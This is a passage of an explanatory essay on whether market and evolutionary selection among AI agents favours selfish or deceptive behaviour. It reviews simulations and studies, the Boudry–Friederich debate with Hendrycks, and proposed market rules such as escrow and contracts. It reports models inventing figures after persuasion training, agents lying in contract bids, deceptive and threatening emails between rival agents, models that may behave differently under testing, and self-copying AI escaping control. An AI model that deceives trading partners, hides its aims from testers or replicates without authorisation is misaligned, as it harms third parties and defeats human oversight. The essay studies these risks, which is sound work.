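| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
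| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

In large groups, the selfish attitude took over in every game and welfare collapsed. The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is about what a group of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed (24%). That figure is above zero because the worst possible result is for 31 players to contribute in vain.

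Small groups did better for two reasons. Willis and colleagues point to the higher chance that a small group consists entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of 4 and practically never in a group of 64. Under the game's rules, contributors also get less back in large groups. A player who contributes 1 unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. The result therefore applies best to resources that many anonymous agents share, such as an online service that slows down when too many assistants use it, and much less to a negotiation between two agents.

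The researchers also varied the strength of selection, β. With β at 4, a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of copying to 60%, and the collective share in large groups falls to between 3% and 6%. With β at 0.25, the same lead gives a 50.6% chance of copying, and the collective share stays between 23% and 36%. Welfare in large groups remains poor at both settings, at no more than 26%.

But a selfish instruction doesn't always produce ruthless play, so counting selfish users can exaggerate the harm. Under strong selection (β = 4), only 12% of users in the small-group common resource game were collective, yet welfare reached 94%, higher than under weaker selection. Most users had switched to Gemini with a selfish attitude, and in groups of 4 Gemini's selfish strategies left enough of the stock for it to regrow.

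The successful model families also differ from those of 2025, when OpenAI's model died out in the tournament that Gemini won. Here, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies led two of the three large-group games, and Claude Haiku 4.5's led the third. GPT probably succeeds in the public goods game because its selfish strategies give so little. Gemini's more often open by contributing, which is almost entirely a loss in a group of 64. This simulation supports the view that payoff-based copying spreads selfish instructions in large groups, but it gives no reason to expect any one company's models to keep winning.

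Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk rather than predictions. Their users can't communicate during the games, and the assistants' strategies are fixed in advance. The imitation model also omits switching costs, brand loyalty and every preference other than payoff. A uniform switching cost would slow selection, but the setup with the higher payoff would still gain users. Loyalty could work in either direction, depending on which brand has it. A preference for assistants that behave decently could reverse the outcome. If users valued decency at more than 0.1 on the payoff scale, a selfish assistant with a payoff lead of 0.1 would lose users.

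### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Selection can also act during training, if a developer keeps the outputs that sold best and trains the next version on them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

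For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions. They then had the trained and untrained models compete before the simulated audience on new material, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content.

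The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how many messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
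| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which sound much larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, by about 2 to 3 percentage points from roughly 25%.

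"Disinformation" here means only a number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o judged to be absent from the source. In one example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave at least 78. That is a bad error in a news post, but it is not the same as a deliberate lie.

These results don't show that deception caused the gains. Llama's sales pitches improved by 5.9 points, while the share with misrepresentations rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, where an honest version would have won half the time, they would account for less than 0.2 points. (Human readers found that GPT-4o had missed two of ten misleading pitches, which is too few to change this much.) Nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, presumably more persuasive writing. In other cases, too, success and deception didn't rise together. Qwen misrepresented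 products more often, but its sales hardly improved. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

Training itself might make a model embellish more, whatever the audience prefers. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so they can't rule this out.

The simulated audience is another limitation. Each member follows a short character sketch, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm with the character sketches, and in 13 with the demographic profiles. With those profiles, misrepresentation and populism rose every time, but the other harms often fell.

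El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare Llama's product descriptions from before and after text-feedback training. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to what the simulation predicted, so the sales skill carries over to humans, at least in this task. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication. They also note that future buyers may send AI agents to shop for them, which would make simulated customers fairly realistic.

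Two papers from 2026 give this view mixed support. *Used Car Salesbots?* found strategic deception among language models in simulated bargaining, and warns that training agents to maximise financial gain carries the same risk. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the deception rate was only 2 points higher after 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business outcomes, which is no clear change. The training run was short, so this is weak evidence that such training doesn't increase deception.

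In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. Two agents with private information about their abilities bid for a contract, and a simulated client chose between them. After one session, an agent reflected on the result and revised its strategy. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this revision, and it lied more often.

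Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term for a strategy that rivals can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test that, since it has only one revision and no population in which one strategy could displace another. The agents were also deceptive from the start. Even without permission to deceive, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. In multi-round bidding without self-revision, permission to deceive increased the number of lies in all seven pairings of models, but the reported win rate fell in six and stayed level in the other.

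In a simulated vending business, a model's performance also did not predict how often it sent deceptive, manipulative, collusive or threatening emails to rival agents. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) put 12.6% of emails between rival agents in these categories in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*.

### Harmful traits that accompany profitable ones

Even if deception contributes so little to sales, competition could still spread it, because an unprofitable trait can spread if it tends to come with a profitable one. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this possibility, with accuracy rather than honesty as the trait at risk.

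Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt one arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carry no penalty, but every token (a word or part of a word) the agent writes costs 1 unit. When an agent's balance falls below zero, the researchers replace it with a new agent, whose prompt is a reworded version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

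The two markets put similar pressure on the agents at the start. The average agent lost about 215 units a round in the first market and 209 in the second. Breaking even required 80% accuracy in the first market and answers of no more than 100 tokens in the second. By the last round, accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second, average answer length had fallen from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

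In the second market, selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, though nothing rewarded wrong answers in themselves. Models do long calculations better when they write out the working, which takes more tokens. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a third condition without selection, a comparison that El and Zou lacked. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could be chance. The collapse in the second market therefore came from selection, not the rewording.

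This is good evidence for Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. The agents could not have been scheming, because they never learned how the market paid them, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were correct. The collapse isn't evidence for ruthlessness, since no agent gained by exploiting another. It also required a customer who kept paying full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. In most businesses, customers notice bad arithmetic fairly quickly. They may take much longer to notice that an agent has exaggerated a product's qualities or hidden a cheaper option, so an honest agent could lose business to one that is more persuasive but less accurate.

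## The view that developers and customers breed agents for good behaviour

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept most of his premises but reject his conclusion. They agree that AI systems vary, inherit traits and compete. But they argue that people decide which systems to build, sell and withdraw, and that people mostly don't want selfish ones. They therefore expect AI to develop more like dogs, which people bred, than like wolves.

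### More and less Darwinian processes

Lewontin's three conditions are a minimum, and very different processes meet them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes "paradigm" from "marginal" cases. He compares populations on many dimensions, such as how faithfully traits pass to offspring, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals that reproduce sexually are close to the paradigm. Empires are marginal, because they grow and shrink but have no clear offspring. So are most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

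Boudry and Friederich place AI development some way from a typical case of natural selection. Developers redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from each other, which mixes lines of descent. The most important factor is whether anyone with foresight directs the process, a dimension the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used to describe human culture. Foresight can guide both which variants arise and which survive. Boudry and Friederich think its effect on survival matters more, because an intelligent selector who keeps only tame variants will end up with tame systems even if the variants arise at random.

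Selection still operates when a breeder directs it. The replicator equation applies to spaniels as well as wolves, but the breeder determines which traits raise a spaniel's fitness. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only when selection is blind.

Hendrycks anticipated this argument in an appendix. He thinks developers have little real choice, because a developer that doesn't pick the most competitive system loses to one that does. If somebody breeds an AI to be competitive, he sees no useful difference between artificial and natural selection. He has a point about the label, but his conclusion still depends on what makes an agent competitive, and neither paper measures that.

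Darwin also described unconscious selection, a case between deliberate breeding and blind nature in which people keep their best animals without planning to change the breed. The users in the 512-user simulation do something similar when they copy a peer's successful setup without seeing how it succeeded. Boudry and Friederich say that ideas people copy without much reflection evolve fairly blindly. By their standard, selection by customers who look only at results is less like domestication than selection by a laboratory that inspects its models before release.

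### Dogs, airliners and purchasing agents

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think current AI systems qualify easily, since GPT-5 didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Dog owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them. In the plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry thinks AI companies do much the same when they hurry to update a chatbot that has encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his spouse.

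Competition between breeders need not prevent them from selecting for good behaviour. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, although critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners on safety.

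The airline comparison works less well for agents that deal with other people's agents. Passengers care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas a customer whose purchasing agent deceives a supplier saves money at the supplier's expense. The customer may eventually face legal penalties or a damaged reputation, but neither is automatic.

Fighting dogs are a closer comparison. Breeders selected them to be vicious towards other animals or strangers, but not towards their owners. Boudry and Friederich use them to show that domestication produces whatever the breeder wants, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". They call an AI selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An agent that cheats strangers because its owner likes the profits is ruthless but not selfish in that sense. So even if their argument is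 entirely right, it gives a much better reason to expect agents to be loyal to their principals than to expect them to be honest with everyone else.

In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), Eric Drexler also likens AI development to animal breeding, but he finds the comparison less comforting. He worries about systems that become very good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms did what their makers selected them to do, but in his view they still caused addiction and polarisation.

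### An agent that only looks docile

The biggest difference between breeding dogs and selecting AI agents is probably that a capable agent, unlike a dog, might find out which traits people are looking for and pretend to have them. If such an agent has selfish aims and knows that people discard selfish agents, it has a reason to hide those aims.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this story assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian version would need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. This works as a reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust an agent, because unwanted aims could also come from flawed training, which Boudry and Friederich set aside as outside their subject. If customers reject only the cheating they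 can see, they will also accept an agent that isn't scheming but happens to cheat only where nobody looks.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry pressed the objection further in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think even breeding is riskier with AI than with animals, because developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that keeps humans in charge of animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which left them in charge.

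In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This shows that ability in one field needn't bring a tendency to escape control. But a negotiating agent, unlike a chess program, is more useful the better it understands people, and the same skill would help it mislead its owner.

Müller and his colleagues also point out that control is dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and users, hobbyists and attackers will each favour different traits. Boudry compares them to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He argues that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. This is persuasive where tastes differ. But most buyers want a lower price and most sellers want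 a higher one, so thousands of independent customers could all favour agents that bargain harder.

Boudry accepts that some of the people selecting agents will want harmful traits. He compares the resulting agents to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. This is a large concession on the question of whether ruthless agents will spread, because an agent that cheats a supplier does much the same harm whether evolution or a company's intentions made it ruthless.

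The two sides agree more about testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says that breeders worked this way for millennia. Breeding this way sometimes went wrong, however, and his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

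### What they concede to Hendrycks

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves and competing for computing power and money without human supervision. They expect selection among such systems to favour dominance and self-preservation, which would gravely endanger human societies. They also admit that nobody can predict exactly which pressures will shape future systems, and that a rogue actor or an accident could release AI from human control. However, they think a feral AI might escape blind selection if it were intelligent enough to plan its own successors.

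In 2026 Boudry went further, writing that a release of self-replicating AI seems bound to happen at some point. He supports a ban on releasing such agents, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues are more alarmed, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

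An ordinary commercial agent that treats its trading partners badly is still not feral, because a customer can cancel it and a developer can withdraw it. Hendrycks doubts that these powers will last. He argues that once a business depends on an agent, removing it may be as impractical as shutting down the internet to redesign it more securely.

### Cowen's two considerations

In the Marginal Revolution post that asked Hendrycks for a formal model, the economist Tyler Cowen named two things it should include. One is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Cowen doesn't want ruthless employees or research assistants and doubts that everyone else does. He allows that some people may, depending on the context, and gives finance bots as a possible exception.

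Cowen also suggests that people can offer AI agents contracts. Economists study how a principal can motivate an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps the rest of the gain from its work, it has every reason to work well, and a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about the average payout) will accept those terms. A risk-averse agent wants some protection against bad luck, which weakens its incentive, so it shirks a little. Cowen adds that if AI agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

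A contract might motivate an agent's developer more than the agent itself, which has no obvious use for a bonus. The contract could also make things worse for third parties, because a developer that receives a share of every saving earns as much when its agent gets the saving by lying to a supplier as when it gets an equal saving honestly.

The 512-user simulation covers only part of Cowen's list, because its users choose assistants by payoff alone and can't write contracts.

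### Four features that tournaments leave out

Boudry and Friederich don't offer a formal model either, but what they describe fits into the arithmetic of the tournaments. For each type of agent, that arithmetic has two steps:

Fitness of a type = the sum, over all types it might meet, of (chance of meeting that type) × (payoff against it)

New share of a type = the sum, over all parent types, of (parent's old share × parent's fitness ÷ average fitness) × (fraction of the parent's copies that turn out to be this type)

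Deployment can change the payoffs, how likely agents are to meet each other, which types of agent exist and what fraction of copies resemble their parents. The earlier one-round example, in which 30 cooperators average 1.5 points and 30 defectors average 3, shows how large each change would have to be for cooperators to do better than defectors.

**Reputation changes payoffs in later matches.** Suppose that each agent plays a series of one-round matches with strangers, and that cooperators can defect against known cheats without damaging their own reputations. If every record is public, a cooperator averages 2 points in each match after the first and a defector averages 1. After three matches, the cooperators are ahead by 5.5 points to 5. If records are incomplete, cooperators do better in these later matches only if they recognise more than 60% of the cheats they meet. Reputation therefore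 fails where a cheat can easily open a new account or fake its ratings. A reputation for toughness can even favour ruthless agents, because a seller who knows that a buyer's agent never gives way may offer it the best price at once.

If agents can leave bad partners and stay with good ones, cooperators will meet more cooperators and defectors will be left with each other. In the example, cooperators do better once more than five in seven of each type's matches are with the same type. They won't reach that share if switching is expensive, if there is nobody else to deal with, or if fraud is discovered only after the money is gone. An exploiter with a steady supply of new partners can also cheat each one and leave before it retaliates, which has the same effect as the short matches in which Gemini won its tournament.

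**Oversight changes which strategies principals allow or keep.** A principal can forbid lying in advance, which makes that strategy unavailable, or withdraw an agent after catching it. If principals removed half of the defectors before each round of copying, the two types in the example would stay level. With 48 defectors among the 60 agents, principals would have to remove two thirds, because the few remaining cooperators seldom meet each other and score badly. Oversight of this kind is therefore easier to establish early than late. It does nothing if principals see only the final price, and it favours cheating if they see the cheating and approve, since they will then replace the honest agents for underperforming.

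**Retraining changes what is inherited.** In his appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, which requires variation to persist "without developmental bias". Roughly, this means that copies must not differ from their parents in a consistent direction, and retraining causes such differences. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still occur when this one is broken, but a profitable trait is no longer guaranteed to spread.

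In the example, defectors always outscore cooperators, but they eventually disappear if developers retrain more than two in five new defectors into cooperators in every generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes a similar possibility in human culture, where people learn from peers as well as parents, and a trait can spread even if it lowers the fitness of the people who have it.

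Boudry relies on this feature when he says that AI labs invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it. This works only if the developer notices the behaviour and objects to it. If a model can tell when its developer is testing it, retraining may change only how it behaves in tests. A developer that trains on sales figures could turn cooperators into defectors. Once a developer has published a model's weights, customers who preferred the ruthless version can keep using it.

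## The view that the rules of interaction decide which agents spread

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents, while Boudry and Friederich expect people to breed considerate ones. A third view is that selection favours whatever behaviour the rules of interaction reward, so the same models could cheat in one marketplace and trade honestly in another. In the earlier example of tit-for-tat against always-defect, changing only the match length changed which strategy won.

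*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It tested six models on the same social dilemmas with and without rules that support cooperation. Without such rules, the models mostly defected, and selection made things slightly worse. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection led to almost full cooperation. But the researchers supplied honest mediators and enforceable contracts ready-made, and agent markets are only beginning to build their own.

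### Six models, four dilemmas, four kinds of rule

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of players three times.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma that gave 2 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and 3 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator. The public goods game was like the one in the 512-user simulation, but with three players and contributions multiplied by 1.5 instead of doubled. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each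 wants to undercut the other.

The models played each game once without any extra rule, and then under four kinds of rule:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three.
- Reputation: play continues in the same way, but partners change every round. Each player sees its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the players that partner had met.
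- Mediation: players may let a mediator choose their move. The mediator announces in advance what it will play, depending on how many players delegate to it.
- Contracts: a contract attaches a payment between the players to each possible move. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. Players could then choose whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

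### How a rule can make cooperation pay

The prisoner's dilemma shows how these rules work. When the game is repeated, a match lasts five rounds on average. Against grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects, a player who keeps cooperating earns about 10 points. A player who defects from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the next four, for a total of 7.

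A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. A good contract might make any defector transfer 2 points to the other player. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this that doesn't require the players to care about each other. Suppose a one-off game has an equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own move, and another outcome that every player prefers. Mediators and contracts can each make the better outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough.

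The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of these rules. A player who expects everyone else to refuse a contract gains nothing by signing it. Whether real models reached the cooperative equilibrium varied a great deal between rules.

### What selection did under each rule

The table scales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores do not measure the share of cooperative moves. The columns for single games apply this scale to the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

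| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
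| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and calculated 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics from the measured payoffs. This is strong selection, because a model that kept a payoff lead of 0.1 over a rival would grow about 22,000-fold relative to it.

The effect of the rules is clearest in GPT-4o's results. Without any rule, it was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection removed it for that. With a mediator, selection removed it again, this time for cooperating too little, because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it worked out which choice was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

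Much of the improvement after selection therefore came from removing players that used the rules badly. Selection favoured competence, and the rules determined whether a competent player would cooperate. That supports the third view, but it also means the models that spread were not necessarily kinder. In their written reasoning, the most common justifications for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the other players' likely best responses. Without the rules, the same models defected almost every time. An agent that succeeds in a market with enforced contracts may still cheat when dealing with somebody outside it.

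The two Gemini 3 models did best overall, but not under every rule. Under both kinds of reputation they had the two lowest average scores, although the margins of error are wide. With contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning scored 1.14 in the mixed population, while Claude scored 0.56. A score above 1 is possible because side payments let one player profit at another's expense. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, though that average varied a lot between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. After selection, Claude's score with contracts rose from 0.56 to 0.80 because there were fewer defectors to take advantage of it.

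These groups had only two or three members, and size could matter a lot. In the 512-user simulation, where anonymous players had no contracts or mediators, welfare collapsed in groups of 64. A contract that needs every signature might not prevent this in a group that large. If each player independently has a 95% chance of signing, all the players sign 86% of the time in a group of three, but only 4% of the time in a group of 64.

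### Reputation helped least

Reputation recovered only 23% to 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, and nobody knows whether selection would have raised that figure. Replicator dynamics requires a table of what each model earns against every other model. No such table exists under reputation, because a model's score depends on its whole sequence of partners and what they had done to others. The finding that selection increased cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation, the rule that online marketplaces use most.

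In a simple record, a player who defected to punish a cheat looks exactly like a cheat. The fuller record solves this in theory by showing whom the player was facing, yet the models cooperated less when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may handle long histories badly.

A good record also helped surprisingly little. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. If the partner had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, increasing the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32. The payoff should have risen, since a good record is more useful when more rounds are likely to follow.

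Reputation here, however, meant only that players saw raw lists of moves, with no ratings and no shared standard of what counts as bad behaviour. A marketplace that summarises each agent's record might get better results, provided the record is genuine.

### The rules were free

In the experiment, mediators always did what they had announced and contracts always paid out, but in a market somebody has to provide and pay for that reliability.

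Contracts are very sensitive to weak enforcement. Under the contract that fines a defector 2 points, if the other player can collect the fine only 40% of the time, defecting against a cooperator earns 2.2 points on average, while cooperating earns 2. In this example, enforcement has to work more than half the time for cooperating to earn more than defecting. Enforcement also requires someone to observe the defection. In the game, everyone can see whether a player defected. But if a supplier's agent exaggerates its costs, the buyer may never find out, and then the contract can't be enforced.

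Real agreements also need enforceable terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which two copies of the same model cross a board and pay a coloured chip for each square. Each starts with chips of mostly one colour, so it may need the other's help to reach the goal. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can break those promises. Across six models, 32% of the promised payments failed.

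The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. When a program transferred the agreed chips automatically, the players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, a judge model read the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the program and 46% with the judge.

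Players did worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract, more because they misunderstood it than because of the judge. Under both kinds of contract, they agreed to pay for about 1.3 of each other's squares, when each needed 2. When the contract was written as a program, they made further deals to cover the rest. When it was in ordinary language, they more often stopped trading, as if it already covered everything they needed.

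The contracts also helped some players much more than others. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, the program raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. That is good for fairness, but it gives an agent with other options little reason to accept a contract, so selection might not favour agents that do. (The study used fairly small, older models and paired each only with itself. Stronger models might find terms that benefit both sides.)

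### Building the rules into agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to provide what these experiments assume. Each agent would have a permanent digital identity, and marketplaces would issue it signed credentials, such as proof of completed sales, that other agents could check. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules and expel them from the network. They might also ban transactions with unregistered agents. For some purposes, an agent's owner would have to prove that they are a unique human, which would stop one person from posing as thousands.

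To enforce the rules, automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious behaviour, other automated systems could freeze an account or a transaction, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. All of them would rely on tamper-proof records of what each agent did. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying these ideas first in small supervised markets, such as one that manages a university's energy use. They give no evidence that this design works. They expect that without deliberate effort, an agent economy will emerge by accident, with few of these protections.

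Some of the parts already exist, at least as prototypes. The most common is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that because nobody can sue an agent, a program on a blockchain should serve as the agreement, the escrow holder and the court. A cheated customer may still be able to sue the agent's owner, but hardly anyone would do that over a purchase worth a few dollars.

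ACP, from Virtuals Protocol, is an escrow system already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how payments go to a shared program, which releases them to the provider after another agent evaluates the work. The security survey *SoK* (2026) warns that this moves the problem to the evaluator. A provider could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or flood the pool of evaluators with its own. A corrupt evaluator is much worse than the mediators in *CoopEval*, which had no interests of their own and had to publish their plans.

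The larger companies' payment systems focus more on whether an agent has permission to pay. OpenAI and Stripe have a different protocol with the same initials, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to Nordic APIs' *A Guide to 5 Agent Payment Protocols*, it gives agents single-use payment tokens that expire. This limits how much a confused or hijacked agent can spend, but doesn't check what the seller delivers. The security survey lists Google's AP2 as supporting escrow, while *TessPay* (2026) says AP2 doesn't address verification before payment. Both could be right, because the escrow in the survey ends when the two parties confirm the deal, and a confirmation isn't an independent check.

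Several proposals from 2026 would add such a check. Stone (2026), in *VCAP*, describes a standard way for marketplaces to hold money, verify the work automatically, and then pay or refund. It is a draft by one person at the company SwarmSync.AI, and no standards body has adopted it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and blocks any action that would break the agreement. In its example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000, may share personal data only with the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. Before each action, the agent must prove mathematically that it will stay within these limits. The escrow pays out once the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, and otherwise refunds the money at the deadline. This gives strong protection for terms that a program can check against a record, but it can't establish whether a hotel's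 rating is honest.

Work that is hard to verify needs a way to settle disputes that is closer to a court. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent deposit a stake before it starts. The customer can challenge the result within a set period by putting up an equal sum, and if automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If an agent gains 100 by cheating and loses its stake only one time in four, the stake has to exceed 400 for honesty to be more profitable on average. Stakes that large could keep small but honest providers out of the market.

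### Who benefits from the cooperation

Rules that make agents cooperate can harm others. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers keep their price at 5 instead of competing it down to 2. After selection, the average payoff in that game was 5.00 under each of repetition, mediation and contracts. The table's scale counts this as complete success, but in a real market it would be price-fixing at the customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

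Escrow and insurance have a similar limit, because they mostly protect the parties to the deal. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), for instance, describes insurance that compensates a user if a verifier finds that the provider's agent broke a stated rule, such as staying within the permitted scope or getting permission before destructive actions. An agent could follow both rules while lying to a supplier on the user's behalf.

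The third view also leaves open who will choose the rules. A marketplace with strict escrow and large stakes may attract buyers who have been cheated elsewhere, or it may lose sellers to a rival with looser requirements. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how well an agent economy is separated from the human one, and that changing this requires many parties to act together. The companies that could build better rules may therefore face their own social dilemma, in which each would like the others to take on the burden.

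## Whether exploiting others keeps paying once exploiters are common

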